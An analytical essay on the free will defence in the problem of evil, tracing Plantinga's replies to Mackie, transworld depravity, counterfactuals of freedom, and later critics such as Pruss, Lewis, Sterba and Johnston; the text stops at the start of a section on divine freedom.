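In "The Free Will Defence" (1965), Plantinga sets out Mackie's argument as a deduction. An omnipotent God can create any logically possible state of affairs, and it is logically possible that all free people always do right. So God can create free men "such that they always do what is right". If he can do this and is wholly good, any free people he creates will always do right.

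Since God cannot create people whom he did not create, Plantinga repairs the first premise on Mackie's behalf: God can create any state of affairs, provided there is no contradiction in saying that *God creates it*. Mackie therefore needs the sentence "God creates free men such that they always do what is right" to be free of contradiction, and Plantinga finds two meanings in it:

- God creates free people and brings it about that they always freely do right.
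- God creates free people, and these people always do right.

If freedom is libertarian, it is a contradiction to say that God causes people always to do right freely, and not even an omnipotent God could make it true. It is possible that God creates free people and they always do right, but this is only one way things might turn out. To reach his conclusion, Mackie would have to add that if this outcome is possible and God is good, it will happen. Plantinga sees no reason to believe that, since whether people do right is up to them.

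A teacher is in a similar position if she wants all her pupils to pass an examination honestly. She cannot bring this about by writing their answers for them, because then they would not have passed honestly. They could all pass by their own efforts, but if one fails, it does not follow that she is a bad teacher.

The two meanings correspond to the ensuring claim and the possibility claim. Neither claim covers the employer's method, in which God creates only people he knows will do right, and Plantinga admits he feels there is more to Mackie's argument than he has so far answered. God is omniscient, so he knows what anyone he might create would do. For every person who does wrong, there seems to be a possible person exactly like him except that he never does, and the question is why God did not create that person instead.

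### Smith in Stuttgart

Plantinga first defines a "possible person" as a complete description of a human being that involves no contradiction. A complete description specifies, for every property a human could have, whether this one has it. It might include having red hair, being born in Stuttgart in 1910, and being six feet tall at fourteen. God "instantiates" a possible person by creating someone who fits every part of the description.

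Some of these descriptions include the property of always freely doing right. One of them might describe a man called Smith, who at some point is free to do a wrong action that Plantinga calls A. If A is keeping a wallet he has found, then according to the description he hands it in.

Suppose God wants to create Smith as a red-haired man, born in Stuttgart, who freely hands in a wallet he has found. God can give Smith the red hair and the birthplace, and can leave him free to keep the wallet. But if God causes Smith to hand it in, Smith does not do so freely. If God leaves the choice to Smith, and Smith would in fact keep the wallet, he does not hand it in at all. So God can create Smith as described only if Smith, left free, would hand the wallet in.

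Plantinga argues that if God changed what Smith would do before creating him, Smith would be no freer than if God caused him to act directly. If God makes it true that Smith would hand the wallet in, and then creates Smith, God has still brought it about that Smith hands it in.

An objector can still shorten the descriptions to mention the choices a person faces but not what he chooses. God can then create anyone who fits a description, but the objector has to show that someone who fits one of them would always do right if God created him. Plantinga grants that there may be such a person but denies that there must be. He says it is possible that every free person God could create would do wrong at least once. In that case God could have avoided moral evil only by creating no free people.

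This reply relies heavily on where the burden of proof lies. Mackie says that theism is self-contradictory, so any premise he adds to the theist's beliefs to derive the contradiction must be necessarily true. If a premise merely happens to be true, the theist can deny it without contradicting himself. If God could in fact have created a faultless Smith, we might reasonably wonder why he did not, but that would not show that the theist's beliefs are contradictory.

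Plantinga also offers a proof that God's existence and moral evil do not contradict each other. Two statements are consistent if a third is consistent with the first and, together with it, implies the second. Plantinga's first statement is that God is omnipotent, omniscient and all-good. He adds that God creates some free people and that every possible free person does at least one wrong action. Together these statements imply that there is moral evil, so if they could all be true together, God and moral evil can exist together.

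He treats the amount of evil the same way. Perhaps only one group of people who could exist together would do more good than evil, and perhaps that group would do exactly as much evil as we find in the world. Nobody has any reason to believe this, but a defence needs only a possible story.

### The mayor's price

In two 1974 books, *God, Freedom, and Evil* and *The Nature of Necessity*, Plantinga restated his reply in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. His main example is Curley Smith, a corrupt mayor of Boston. Smedes, the director of highways, wants to build a road through an old church, and Curley drops his opposition for a $35,000 bribe. Smedes then lies awake wondering whether Curley would have taken $20,000.

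If Smedes's question has an answer, it is a counterfactual of freedom, a statement of what a particular person would freely choose in particular circumstances. Suppose Curley would have accepted the $20,000. Then there is a possible world in which Smedes offers it and Curley freely refuses, but God could not have brought that world about. He could have arranged everything up to the offer and left Curley to decide, but Curley would then have accepted. If Curley would have refused, God could not have brought about the world in which he freely accepts. Either way, God could not have brought about every possible world. Plantinga called the assumption that God can do so "Leibniz's Lapse", after the philosopher Leibniz, who held that God chose the best of all possible worlds.

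Suppose God wants Curley to refuse a bribe freely, and can decide only which of the two sums Smedes will offer. Curley might be someone who would accept either sum, only the larger, only the smaller, or neither.

| If offered $20,000, Curley would | If offered $35,000, Curley would | Can God have Curley freely refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | refuse | Yes, with either offer |
| refuse | accept | Yes, with the smaller offer |
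| accept | refuse | Yes, with the larger offer |
| accept | accept | No |

In the middle two cases God gets an honest mayor by choosing the offer, without interfering with his will. Mackie needs this method if compatibilism is false. In the last case the method fails, although Curley is as free as in the others and could refuse either sum.

Transworld depravity extends the same problem to a whole life. Take every possible life in which Curley is free and never does wrong. He suffers from transworld depravity if each of these lives includes a choice at which he would do wrong if God brought about everything in that life up to that moment and then left him free. Despite the name, he need not have a wicked character. One unkind word in eighty years would be enough, and nothing would force him to say it. Plantinga claims that everyone God could have created might suffer from this condition. If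 everyone did, God could have had moral good only by accepting some moral evil.

This is hard to believe as a description of the facts. Suppose God could place Charles, the commissioner, in any of a hundred different lives, each with ten chances to steal, and that he has a 90% chance of resisting each time. In any one life, the chance that he never steals is about 35%. If the facts about what he would do were settled at random with these odds, the chance that he would steal in all hundred lives would be about one in four billion billion. God would also have countless other people to choose from.

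Plantinga needs only one possible combination of facts in which everyone would go wrong, however unlikely it is. Mackie's argument likewise requires only that a hundred right choices in a row be possible, even if they are improbable. But if the question is whether evil makes God's existence *unlikely*, the improbability of Plantinga's combination should count heavily against his defense.

### Mackie's answer

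Mackie replied in the ninth chapter of *The Miracle of Theism* (1982). If God had to work with the fact that Curley would accept the bribe, that fact held before God created anyone. It was also contingent, meaning that it could have been otherwise. Mackie asked how there could be contingent facts, before any free creature existed, that an omnipotent God would have to accept. He called the suggestion "simply incoherent".

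Mackie added that Plantinga had weakened his own case by introducing "essences". An essence, in Plantinga's sense, is what makes a possible person that particular person. Mackie took Plantinga to mean that Curley's essence settles how he would freely choose in each situation. If so, Mackie argued, God could have chosen from an unlimited range of possible essences, some of which would surely belong to people who always freely choose the good. He concluded that his 1955 criticism still held.

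The second objection seems to rest on a misunderstanding. Gale (1990) explains in *Freedom and the Free Will Defense* that an abstract thing can have some properties necessarily and others only by accident. The number two must be even, but it might not have been Igor's favourite object. Likewise, Curley's essence is only accidentally such that he would accept $20,000. In another possible world, Curley has the same essence but would refuse. God can choose any essence he likes, but the essence does not determine what the person would do. So even an unlimited choice of essences does not guarantee that one of them is faultless.

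Mackie's first objection is much harder to answer. God cannot determine what Curley would do, because he would then be determining what Curley does. Curley has not determined it either, since he does not exist yet and, in the case of the $20,000, never receives the offer. Gale thinks that on Plantinga's account, what Curley would do is just a brute fact. He compares Plantinga's God to the Greek gods, whose power was limited by fate, and to a poker player who has to hope for a good hand.

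In *The Free Will Defense Refuted and God's Existence Disproved*, Bradley (2007) uses the same complaint to accuse Plantinga of inconsistency. Plantinga says that omnipotence has only logical limits, so Bradley asks which law of logic prevents God from creating a morally perfect world. A defender of free will can answer that the limit has two parts. Logic prevents God from making Curley refuse freely, and so whether God can create an honest Curley depends on what Curley would freely do. A theist who accepts libertarian freedom already accepts that God does not determine other people's free choices, so she should not be shocked that God does not determine the facts about those choices either. She may still be shocked that these facts hold before the people exist.

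But Mackie cannot press his objection very far without damaging his own argument. If there are no facts about what possible people would freely do, God could not have used them to select faultless people, and the employer's method fails. If there are such facts and God does not control them, they might all have been unfavourable. If God does control them, he controls what people do, and their choices are free only if such control is compatible with freedom. Mackie was willing to say that it is, but he would then be relying on Flew's argument, with its difficulties.

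### What Mackie conceded

Philosophers often quote a sentence from the same chapter as Mackie's concession to Plantinga. Since a certain defence is "formally possible", he writes, we can concede that the problem of evil does not show the central doctrines of theism to be logically inconsistent. Hanna (2022) quotes it in *Resurrecting the Logical Problem of Evil* with Plantinga's name in square brackets before the word "defence".

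The name does not belong there. Sterba (2024), in *God and Purported Logical Arguments from Evil and Suffering*, also presents the concession as a response to Plantinga, but he quotes the lines that follow it, which are about what Mackie calls "absorbed" evils. Someone's suffering is absorbed when it is the object of a kindness that could not exist without it and that is good enough to outweigh it. Mackie concedes that God could allow evils of this kind. He discusses Curley about twenty pages later and concedes nothing there.

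Even the concession about absorbed evils is narrow, because Mackie immediately says that whether it offers "a real solution to the problem is another question". Daniel Howard-Snyder drew a similar distinction in 2013. In his paper's abstract, reproduced in exapologist's *Provocative New Paper on the Logical Problem of Evil by Howard-Snyder* (2013), he says that Mackie's argument fails, "as even he came to recognize", but that Plantinga's defence did not establish this.

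Sterba thinks that Mackie conceded more than he realised. If God may allow completely absorbed evils, and some of these are injustices that people struggle nobly to overcome, then God may allow people to commit injustices. So God need not have created a world in which everyone always does right, and Mackie can no longer object that God did not.

This is correct about the original argument, which was supposed to show that God is incompatible with any evil at all, but it does not settle the question about faultless people. When a cruel man kills a child, nobody ever finds out, and no act of courage or kindness comes of it, no good seems to have absorbed the evil. If a theist explains the killing by the murderer's freedom, Mackie can again ask why God did not create people who would freely have spared the child.

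### Could everyone have been unlucky?

Plantinga's defence depends on the claim that transworld depravity could affect every essence. He says little to support this claim beyond calling it clearly true. In *Transworld sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne (1998) accept his views on freedom, value and counterfactuals but argue that his defence still fails. They say that to *show* that God and evil are consistent, one must use claims that it would be unreasonable to withhold belief from, and they think it is reasonable to withhold belief from Plantinga's claim about transworld depravity.

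Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne define transworld sanctity as the opposite of transworld depravity. A person has it if no faultless life she could lead contains a moment at which she would go wrong if God brought about the life up to that point and left her free. They then ask whether it is even possible that every possible world must contain someone with transworld sanctity, though not necessarily the same person in each.

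If it is necessary that there is a saint, then Plantinga is mistaken. What is necessary is true in every possible world, so there would be a saint even in the world Plantinga imagines, where everyone suffers from transworld depravity. For each possible life in which that saint does no wrong, she both would and would not go wrong at some moment if left free to live it, which is a contradiction. So either Plantinga's world is impossible or the hypothesis about saints is. Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne say they are stumped when they try to find out which.

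One argument for Plantinga's claim is that since one essence could be depraved, and two could be, and so on for any number, all of them could be. One reply is that we can imagine a possible world in which Bill and Jane don't marry, and then a second one, but it does not follow that they marry in no possible world. Mackie's step from freely doing right on several occasions to doing so on every occasion has the same gap. Libertarians could fill that gap with an obvious premise, but nobody has found an equally obvious one for the argument for Plantinga's claim.

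In his later paper, Howard-Snyder argued that Plantinga relies on a disputable picture of how the counterfactuals of freedom are distributed. exapologist (2013) sketches the argument and reports that Howard-Snyder calls this picture "Interworld Plenitude". There are infinitely many essences and infinitely many bundles of facts about what someone would freely do. On Plantinga's picture, different worlds are like different deals in a card game, and in some deals every player gets a bad hand. But there could instead be so many players that, in every deal, someone holds each possible hand, including the faultless one. We do not seem able to tell from our intuitions about possibility which picture is right.

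Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne have a good case against Plantinga's claim to have proved that God and evil are consistent. But they agree with him that the arguments for a contradiction rest on false premises, and their own reasoning does not help Mackie. To show a contradiction, Mackie has to rule out universal depravity, which he cannot do if nobody can tell whether it is possible. So neither side has proved its case, and this is worse for Mackie because he set out to prove a contradiction, while the theist was only defending herself against that charge.

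Other critics have tried to show that universal depravity is impossible. Richard Otte argued in 2009 that, on Plantinga's exact definition, not every essence could suffer from it, and Plantinga accepted the correction. This did the defence little harm, because a definition can be revised. The defence depends on whether God might have been unable to bring about any faultless world, and that question can be asked without the technical term.

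Pruss argued in a 2012 paper that if there are counterfactuals of freedom of the kind Plantinga believes in, then there are two possible worlds, each containing a free creature who never goes wrong, and God must always be able to bring about one or the other. God would then always be able to create some free creature who never goes wrong.

Plantinga can retreat to a weaker claim, which he had already put in brackets in 1974. He said that God might have been unable to create a world with moral good, "or as much good as this one contains", without moral evil. Perhaps God could always have created one faultless creature who makes a few right choices, but not a faultless world with billions of people and as much kindness as this one. Pruss's pair of worlds does not rule that out. But a theist who makes this weaker claim has to compare a small amount of goodness without evil to a large amount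 that comes with murder, and it is not obvious that a good God would prefer the second.

### Doing without the counterfactuals

Many philosophers doubt that there are any true counterfactuals of freedom. Smedes never offered Curley $20,000, so Curley never made a choice that could make it true that he would have accepted. Curley's greed makes it likely that he would have, but on the libertarian view greed does not determine what he does. Perhaps the most we can truthfully say is that he would *probably* have accepted. In that case the table above misleadingly lists facts that do not exist.

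Robert Adams is the best-known of these doubters, but he did not think that the doubt refutes the free will defence. He can explain the defence's basic idea without counterfactuals, by saying that God cannot have people who freely choose right unless he leaves the choice up to them, in which case they may do wrong. According to Pruss, Adams's own defence is that God could not know what people would do before he decided to make them, and so has an excuse for the evils they went on to do. If there are no true counterfactuals about what people would freely do, Mackie's argument is damaged more than Plantinga's, because God can then no longer pick out faultless people in advance and can only give people good characters and hope that they do right.

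Gale's worry is instead that nobody is free if God does know the counterfactuals. Suppose that pressing a button starts a random process that may or may not release poison gas into a stadium of 50,000 people. Someone who presses it by accident has not killed the crowd, even if the gas comes out. But if she knew beforehand that pressing it would release the gas, and pressed it, then she killed them, even though the process was random. God creates Curley knowing that, if created, Curley will take the bribe. Gale concludes that God brings about everything Curley does, including taking the bribe, and that a person is not free if someone else brings about his every act.

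Pruss replies with an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. We count as bringing about an effect that we foresaw only if we also intended it. God foresees that Curley will take the bribe but does not intend him to, so he does not take away Curley's freedom. The reply is debatable, since the person who knowingly gassed the crowd would hardly be excused because she intended only to press the button. If it succeeds, it helps Plantinga but not Mackie. A God who chose people *because* they would do right would intend every right choice they made. By Anscombe's test he would be bringing those choices about, and the people would not be free.

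That is one of several arguments in what Pruss calls a new free will defence, which makes no use of counterfactuals of freedom. Plantinga asked what God might have been unable to do. Pruss attacks Mackie's last step, that a wholly good God would have to create only people who never do wrong. Boone made a similar objection, but Pruss's version states more exactly what it assumes. Like Plantinga, he is concerned with people who are "significantly free", meaning free to do right or wrong. His first argument runs as follows:

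1. Suppose that God's goodness makes it logically impossible for him to create anyone who ever does wrong.
2. God exists necessarily, and it is necessary that he created everyone else who exists.
3. So it is logically impossible for anyone except God to do wrong.
4. A created person is significantly free only if it is logically possible for her to do wrong.
5. So God could not create anyone who is significantly free.
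6. But the greatest conceivable being could create someone who is significantly free.

The last two lines conflict, so the supposition in the first line must be false. Before considering whether there is any evil, a theist can therefore deny that God's nature forbids him to create wrongdoers.

Many theists would accept the second line, but Pruss offers a variation for those who doubt that God exists necessarily. If another sculptor had carved a statue exactly like Michelangelo's *David* from the same block of marble, it would not have been the *David*. Perhaps, in the same way, nobody God made could have existed unless God made them. Then Smith exists only in worlds where God created him, and if God can create only faultless people, there is no possible world in which Smith keeps the wallet.

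Pruss expects many compatibilists to accept the fourth line, and he seems to be right. Determinism does not make wrongdoing logically impossible. Even if earlier causes guarantee that Clara returns the overpayment, she keeps it in some possible world with a different past. On Mackie's assumption, she keeps it in no possible world. A compatibilist can therefore think that Clara is free if her action is merely determined, but not if Mackie's assumption holds.

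Mackie could resist in two places. He could reply, as in the best answer to Boone, that God would not have created Clara if she were going to steal, but this reply is as odd here as it was there. He could also deny that a perfect being must be able to create significantly free people. An atheist need not believe in a greatest conceivable being, and might welcome a conflict between perfect goodness and the power to create free people as one more problem for theism. Pruss answers that no free will defence can work unless God can create such people, so his assumption leaves him no worse off than his rivals. That is a fair answer to other theists but gives an atheist no reason to accept the assumption.

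Pruss claims only that God's nature does not rule out creating a wrongdoer. He does not argue that God would be justified in creating one, and he gives no reason why any particular wrong had to happen. Even if God may create a thief, God might still be obliged to prevent the theft.

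## The creator who blocks only wrong choices

On the page after his question about people who always freely do right, Mackie asked why God should not leave people free to will rightly and intervene only when he sees them beginning to will wrongly. God could then create a thief and stop him from stealing, so he would not need to find people who would always do right on their own. In Bishop's version, God intervenes like this only as a back-up to a good character, but Mackie's God could do it with Charles, the commissioner, as he is.

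Mackie argued that if a wholly good God could block only wrong choices but does not, the only explanation is that even a wrong free choice is not really evil. Its freedom would have to outweigh its wrongness, so that removing both would be a net loss. But theists say the opposite when they talk about sin. Mackie concluded that they could keep the free will solution only by saying that God has made people so free that he cannot control them, which raises a paradox about omnipotence.

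Mackie moves too quickly from "outweighed" to "not really evil". If a surgeon amputates a man's leg to save his life, the loss of the leg is still an evil. A theist can likewise say that a murderer's choice is evil but that God did something good by leaving it to him. She need not be glad of the murder, since the murderer could have used the same freedom to do right. But she does have to say that, for every murder, it was better for God to let the murderer choose it than to stop him choosing it, and many believers would find that hard to say.

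### Three ways to stop a poisoning

Mackie's God intervenes in the will, but he could also intervene later. Suppose Edgar stands to inherit his uncle's house and has bought arsenic to put in his uncle's tea.

God could prevent the wrong choice itself. As Edgar begins to decide to poison his uncle, God fills him with pity, and he throws the arsenic away. By the libertarian standard, Edgar did not freely spare his uncle, because God caused his decision. He is still free on other occasions, including all those when he would choose well without God's help.

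God could let Edgar make a wrong choice and then prevent him from carrying it out. Edgar decides to kill his uncle and sets off with arsenic, but he gets a flat tyre, and by the time he arrives his uncle has left for Spain. Edgar still freely chose murder and deserves blame for that choice. He lacked only the power to do what he chose, and people often lack that for ordinary reasons.

Or God could let Edgar act but prevent the harm. The uncle drinks the tea, and the arsenic affects him no more than sugar would. Edgar has freely chosen to kill and has taken every step he planned, but his uncle is still alive.

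Only stopping the choice would produce Mackie's world without moral evil, because an attempted murder is still wicked. But stopping the act or the harm would also save the uncle, without interfering with Edgar's will. If a theist explains the uncle's death by the value of Edgar's freedom, she has to say why God did not make the arsenic harmless.

### Stalin in a playpen

Lewis was an atheist, but he said he wished the appeal to free will at least some success. In *Evil for Freedom's Sake?* (1993), he points out that God could have put Stalin in a "playpen", arranging things so that nothing he did caused harm, without Stalin ever knowing. Stalin would still have been free to do right or wrong, which is all that Plantinga's definition of significant freedom requires. By that definition, God could even have controlled everything we did except our thoughts and still left us significantly free,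 since some thoughts are wicked.

Lewis answers on the theist's behalf that Stalin's freedom would have been much less significant if little had depended on it. He suggests that a Christian might care about this because Christians believe that everything depends on God's will for its continued existence, and that God made people in his image. On this view, Stalin had a small share of God's power because the lives of millions depended on what he chose, and he would not have had it if little had depended on his choices.

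Lewis then imagines God answering a prayer from a prisoner in the Gulag. God refuses to free him, because if God had been ready to do so, the prisoner's fate would not have been in Stalin's hands, and Stalin's choice would have mattered less. Lewis calls this answer uncomfortable and is undecided about whether it is monstrous.

Lewis also asks why, on this view, we should not leave victims to their fate as God does. One answer, which he credits to Bishop, is that human protection is fallible, so a criminal whom the police are trying to stop is only in a very imperfect playpen. But Lewis cannot explain why we give the criminal's freedom no weight at all. When we pull an attacker off his victim, we do not feel that we have sacrificed something valuable for something more valuable. If a tyrant's power over his prisoners is valuable enough for God to leave them in the Gulag, it should matter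 to us too.

A theist might say that the uncle's death raises a different problem. Steven Boër suggested in 1978 that the question why wicked acts cause harm belongs to the problem of natural evil, since arsenic kills by its chemistry. Lewis points out that this would rule out Plantinga's suggestion that Satan and his cohorts may cause natural evil, because if God can keep Stalin's choices from causing harm, he can do the same with Satan's.

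### Freedom on selected occasions

Lewis also considers a God who blocks only wrong choices. If God knows the counterfactuals of freedom (what each person would freely choose in any situation), he could leave people free only when they would choose well. If Charles would steal from the county on ten of a hundred chances, God would intervene on those ten. Charles would still make ninety free right choices, and the county would lose nothing.

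This looks like a way round transworld depravity. Lewis says it could fail if what Charles would do depended on when God intervened. Perhaps Charles would steal on the first day that God left him free, whichever day that was. God could then delay the theft by intervening, but could prevent it only by never leaving Charles free.

People sometimes freely do right, so God could apparently leave them free on just those occasions. This method fails only if blocking the wrong choices would turn some of the right ones into wrong ones, and Plantinga's defence needs something like this to be true of everyone at once. If God stopped a murder on one island, for example, the defence might require that someone on another island, who had no contact with the first, would then do wrong where he would otherwise have done right. Lewis thinks this is consistent, and so good enough for a defence, but plausible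 only "as a last resort for heroic faith".

He goes on to weigh several other objections to selective freedom:

- God would be deceiving us, since we would think we were free when we were not. Lewis replies that God could tell us, or we could work it out for ourselves.
- God ought to treat everyone alike. Lewis replies that the cases are not alike, because they differ in what people would do if God left them free.
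- Free wrongdoing may be good in itself. Augustine wrote that a runaway horse is better than a stone, which cannot run away, and that a creature who sins freely is likewise better than one who does not sin only because it has no free will. Lewis asks us to think of the victims under the horse's hooves.

Augustine's comparison comes close to the claim that Mackie thought theists would have to make and could not accept.

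Lewis thinks the strongest objection is that this sort of freedom is bogus. It resembles the puzzle about whether someone could have kept the clerk's overpayment if God would not have created her had she kept it. If Charles had stolen on Monday, God would have foreseen it and not left him free. So supposing that he freely stole leads to a contradiction, which suggests that he was never free to steal.

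Lewis replies that we can instead suppose God had firmly decided to leave Charles free on Monday. Then if Charles had stolen, he would have done it freely, and God would have been wrong about him. Theists say that God cannot be wrong, but Lewis argues that we can sometimes reason sensibly about what would follow, even when that includes something impossible.

Lewis compares two human predictors. A time traveller who saw Charles leave the money alone, then went back to Sunday and predicted it, would have seen something else if Charles had stolen. A psychologist who predicted Charles's honesty from his past would simply have been mistaken. Charles's freedom is bogus if God is like the time traveller and real if God is like the psychologist. But on this view God also knows what people would do in situations that never arise, which neither predictor could know. Lewis therefore concludes that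 we do not know whether selective freedom is genuine.

### Free to do right but not wrong

Walter Schultz took another approach in a 2008 paper on what he called "no-risk" libertarian freedom. According to Boone's summary in *Must God Create the Best Available Creatures?*, Schultz understands a free choice as one that no prior conditions cause. Plantinga, by contrast, holds that a free person must be able to choose otherwise. On Schultz's view, God could intervene in our wrong decisions and leave our right ones alone, and we would be free to do right but not to do wrong. Charles could be freely honest on Monday even if he could not have stolen, as long as nothing caused him to be honest.

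Harry Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that people can act freely without having alternatives, using examples much like Bishop's God, who stands ready to step in but never does. Suppose a device in Edgar's brain would make him spare his uncle if he were about to decide on murder, but Edgar takes pity on the old man and the device never acts. He seems to have spared his uncle freely.

Johnson (2022), in *God's Prime Directive*, describes a common libertarian reply. If nothing settles Edgar's decision in advance, the device has nothing to detect until he starts to decide. By then there has been a "flicker" of free decision, which is enough to make him responsible. Johnson suggests that a theist could say the same about God, who could not tell whether someone was about to choose wrongly until it was too late.

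This is also a problem for Mackie, who wanted God to step in when people were "beginning to will wrongly". If that beginning settles what Edgar chooses, he has already chosen wrongly. If it does not, it is only a temptation, and a God who intervened then would also stop people who were about to resist it.

But if a flicker is enough to make Edgar responsible, he has used his freedom to choose between good and evil, and God can still save the uncle. And a God who knows the counterfactuals of freedom does not have to wait for a flicker. The reply therefore protects the free will defence only if there are no such counterfactuals or God does not know them, but Plantinga's own version of the defence relies on them.

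### The God Machine

In a 2012 article, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined human beings building the God Machine, an extremely powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. When someone is about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder, the machine changes his mind before the intention can take hold, without his noticing. It ignores lesser wrongs such as ordinary lying and cheating. It never influences people who choose to do right, and Savulescu and Persson argued that those people would be as free as they are now.

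They were arguing with John Harris, who had objected in 2011 to proposals for making people more moral by biological means. Harris took his main idea from *Paradise Lost*, in which Milton's God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris held that people need the freedom to fall, because there is no virtue in doing what one cannot help doing.

Harris's objection is hard to apply to people the machine never touches. Clara, who returned the clerk's overpayment, has never thought of murdering anyone. If she looks after her sick neighbour for twenty years, her kindness comes from her own concern for him, and it is hard to believe that installing a machine that has no effect on her could make that kindness worthless. The objection is stronger in Edgar's case. When the machine fills him with pity, the pity is not his doing, and he deserves no credit for acting on it.

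Harris's objection also applies only to preventing evil choices, not to preventing them from succeeding. Edgar could choose evil as freely as anyone and still find that his uncle had locked the door. We don't think locks and police forces abolish virtue, so even if Harris is right that we must be free to choose evil, it does not follow that our evil choices must succeed.

### God and the just state

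James Sterba makes this the centre of his case against theism in his 2019 book *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* He argues that God would not allow the horrors that actually happen, because a just state would prevent them if it could. Mackie had made the stronger claim that God would allow no evil at all. One of Sterba's examples is Matthew Shepard, a student in Wyoming whom two men beat and left to die in 1998. A just state would restrict the attackers' freedom to protect the victim's, which matters much more, and Sterba argues that God would do the same if he valued freedom.

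Sterba relies on the Pauline Principle, that we should never do evil so that good may come of it. He allows exceptions when the evil is trivial, easy to repair, or the only way to prevent far greater harm to innocent people. He thinks the principle also covers letting evil happen. *Is Theism Incompatible with the Pauline Principle?* quotes his example of parents who let someone brutally assault their children so that the children can grow morally by forgiving the attacker. We would not think the parents were justified.

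Theists object that if God always prevented horrors, people would have no reason to do so themselves. Sterba answers that God could let some of the harm happen when people who could help do nothing, and make sure they succeed when they try. People would then still have a reason to act, and nobody would suffer the worst harms.

*On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (2021) argues that Sterba's principles, applied consistently, would require God to remove all evils, and that this would restrict human moral decisions too much. But a state can outlaw murder without outlawing rudeness. It may be hard to say exactly where God should draw the line, but that is no reason to think he should leave the worst cases alone.

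### A rule against interfering at all

Johnson agrees with Sterba that theists cannot defend God by saying freedom is valuable. If it is so valuable, God should protect as much of it as possible, and that means stopping people who would destroy the freedom of others. Johnson compares this to political liberty, which a state has to limit to preserve it.

Johnson finds that the free will defence can explain horrors only if God follows an absolute rule never to interfere with free actions or their consequences. He calls this the Divine Prime Directive, after the rule in *Star Trek* that forbids starship crews to interfere with less advanced civilisations. Under this rule, God may not even give a would-be murderer a flat tyre on the way to the crime, or kill the young Hitler with a heart attack. If God made a single exception, people could ask why he had not made another to prevent the Holocaust.

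Elif Nur Balci has suggested that God could not justly reward and punish people if he interfered with what they did. Johnson answers that God could leave people alone when they were going to do right, reward them for it, and step in when they were going to do wrong. God would lose only the chance to punish wrongdoers, and no decent person would allow a murder in order to punish the murderer.

Johnson thinks a better justification would be that freedom is fragile. If God always blocked serious wrongs, people would notice that such acts never succeeded, and might no longer be able to choose them in any real sense. He thinks this view is at least defensible, though he admits it is hard to tell whether it is true. It would explain why God does not stop every murder, but not why he does not stop some of them. Would-be murderers already get flat tyres by chance, and nobody thinks this takes away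 their free will. A few more flat tyres would not make murder seem impossible.

Theists who accepted the rule would also have to reject much of the Bible, where God hardens Pharaoh's heart and stops Abraham from killing his son. Praying for God to guide a surgeon's hand would be useless, and most miracles would be ruled out. God would have no control over the course of history. Johnson concludes that this defence removes the contradiction, but only by describing a God whom almost no theist believes in.

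### A God who may not, or cannot, intervene

Other critics of Sterba have looked for a reason why God should not do what a just state does. One is Reitan (2022), who argues in *Divine Omnipotence, Divine Sovereignty and Moral Constraints on the Prevention of Evil* that constraining someone's freedom is wrong in itself, so anyone who does it needs a justification. We have one when we stop a murderer, because we cannot repair the harm he would do. God can make up for any harm, perhaps in a life after death, so he can be good to the victim without constraining the murderer. Similarly, a teacher might let a playground quarrel run on a little longer if she knew she could put right whatever came of it.

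Reitan does not claim that this is true, only that Sterba has not ruled it out. He adds that theists who accept it must give up the idea that God rules the world as a sovereign. A more immediate difficulty is that even if a doctor could completely cure any injury, including the fear and the painful memories, we would still expect her to pull an attacker off a stranger if she were standing next to them. Reitan also counts blocking the normal effects of an action as constraining freedom, but it is hard to see how God would wrong Edgar by making the arsenic harmless, since nobody has a right to effective poison.

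*In Answer to the Pauline Principle* proposes that victims might reasonably consent to their own suffering. If they did, God would not be using them against their will. But someone who accepts an injury afterwards has not agreed to it beforehand, and a surgeon who operated without permission could not excuse himself by predicting that his patient would be grateful. In *Forty Contributors* (2023), Sterba replied to the contributors to a special issue on his book.

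Mark Johnston takes up the option Mackie left to theists, which is that God cannot control the wills he has made. In *How Did Evil Come into the World?* (2023), he argues that Sterba is not justified in inferring from God's omnipotence that God can prevent evil after creation. An omnipotent being can do whatever is possible, but what is possible may change once he has created something.

In Johnston's story, God wanted to share his own life with creatures who freely put goodness above their own advantage. The first creatures were immensely powerful and intelligent spirits, whom Johnston calls archons, and one of them made the material universe to display its power. If the archons had known that God would frustrate every selfish project, they would have had a compelling reason not to be selfish, and choosing goodness would have been mere prudence. So God had to give up the power to interfere,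 except by offering help that they could refuse. Johnston calls this God's "abjuration". God could not have had the kind of creation he wanted and kept the power to stop these beings.

This answers Mackie's question by denying that God could intervene, but the moral question then arises about God's decision to create free creatures. Johnston compares God to parents who stop closely supervising their sixteen-year-old son. If the son beats up a schoolmate, they have not permitted the beating in the way that a teacher who looked on has. But Johnston adds that the parents would be very much to blame if they had known that their son had psychopathic tendencies. Johnston's God does not know in advance what free creatures will do, but he knows that they may do terrible things. Johnston's defence is that the chance of sharing God's life may be worth the risk.

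Even if that is right, Johnston still needs to show that God had to give up so much. A selfish choice can be tempting without a promise that all its consequences will follow. People embezzle money and cheat their partners even though they know the police would stop them if they tried to commit murder. An archon who could enjoy wealth, fame and power over nature, but could not torture anyone, would still have plenty to gain by putting itself first.

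## God and the saints in heaven, said to be free and unable to sin

Most theists hold that God is free and cannot do wrong, and traditional Christianity adds that people in heaven are free and can no longer sin. Because many theists already believe in God and the blessed, it is harder for them to reply that such beings could not exist or would not really be free, as they can about an imagined person who always freely does right. *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (Pawl and Timpe 2009) opens by quoting Augustine, who says that the saints' freedom will be superior to the freedom God first gave human beings, because it "shall not be able to sin".

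If God and the saints are free and good without being capable of evil, Plantinga's claim that moral good requires the capacity for moral evil cannot be true of everyone. Mackie did not believe in God or heaven, but he can use both cases because his charge is that theists contradict themselves. A theist could answer these cases by saying that God can do wrong but never does, or that the saints might still fall, though few believers would want to say either.

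### The kind of freedom God has

The philosopher Quentin Smith developed the argument from God's freedom in a 1997 book. He distinguished three ways in which someone might be free to live a wholly good life:

- She is *externally* free if nothing outside her determines whether she lives it.
- She is *internally* free if her own past states, together with causal laws, do not determine it.
- She is *logically* free if she lives it in some possible world and fails to live it in another.

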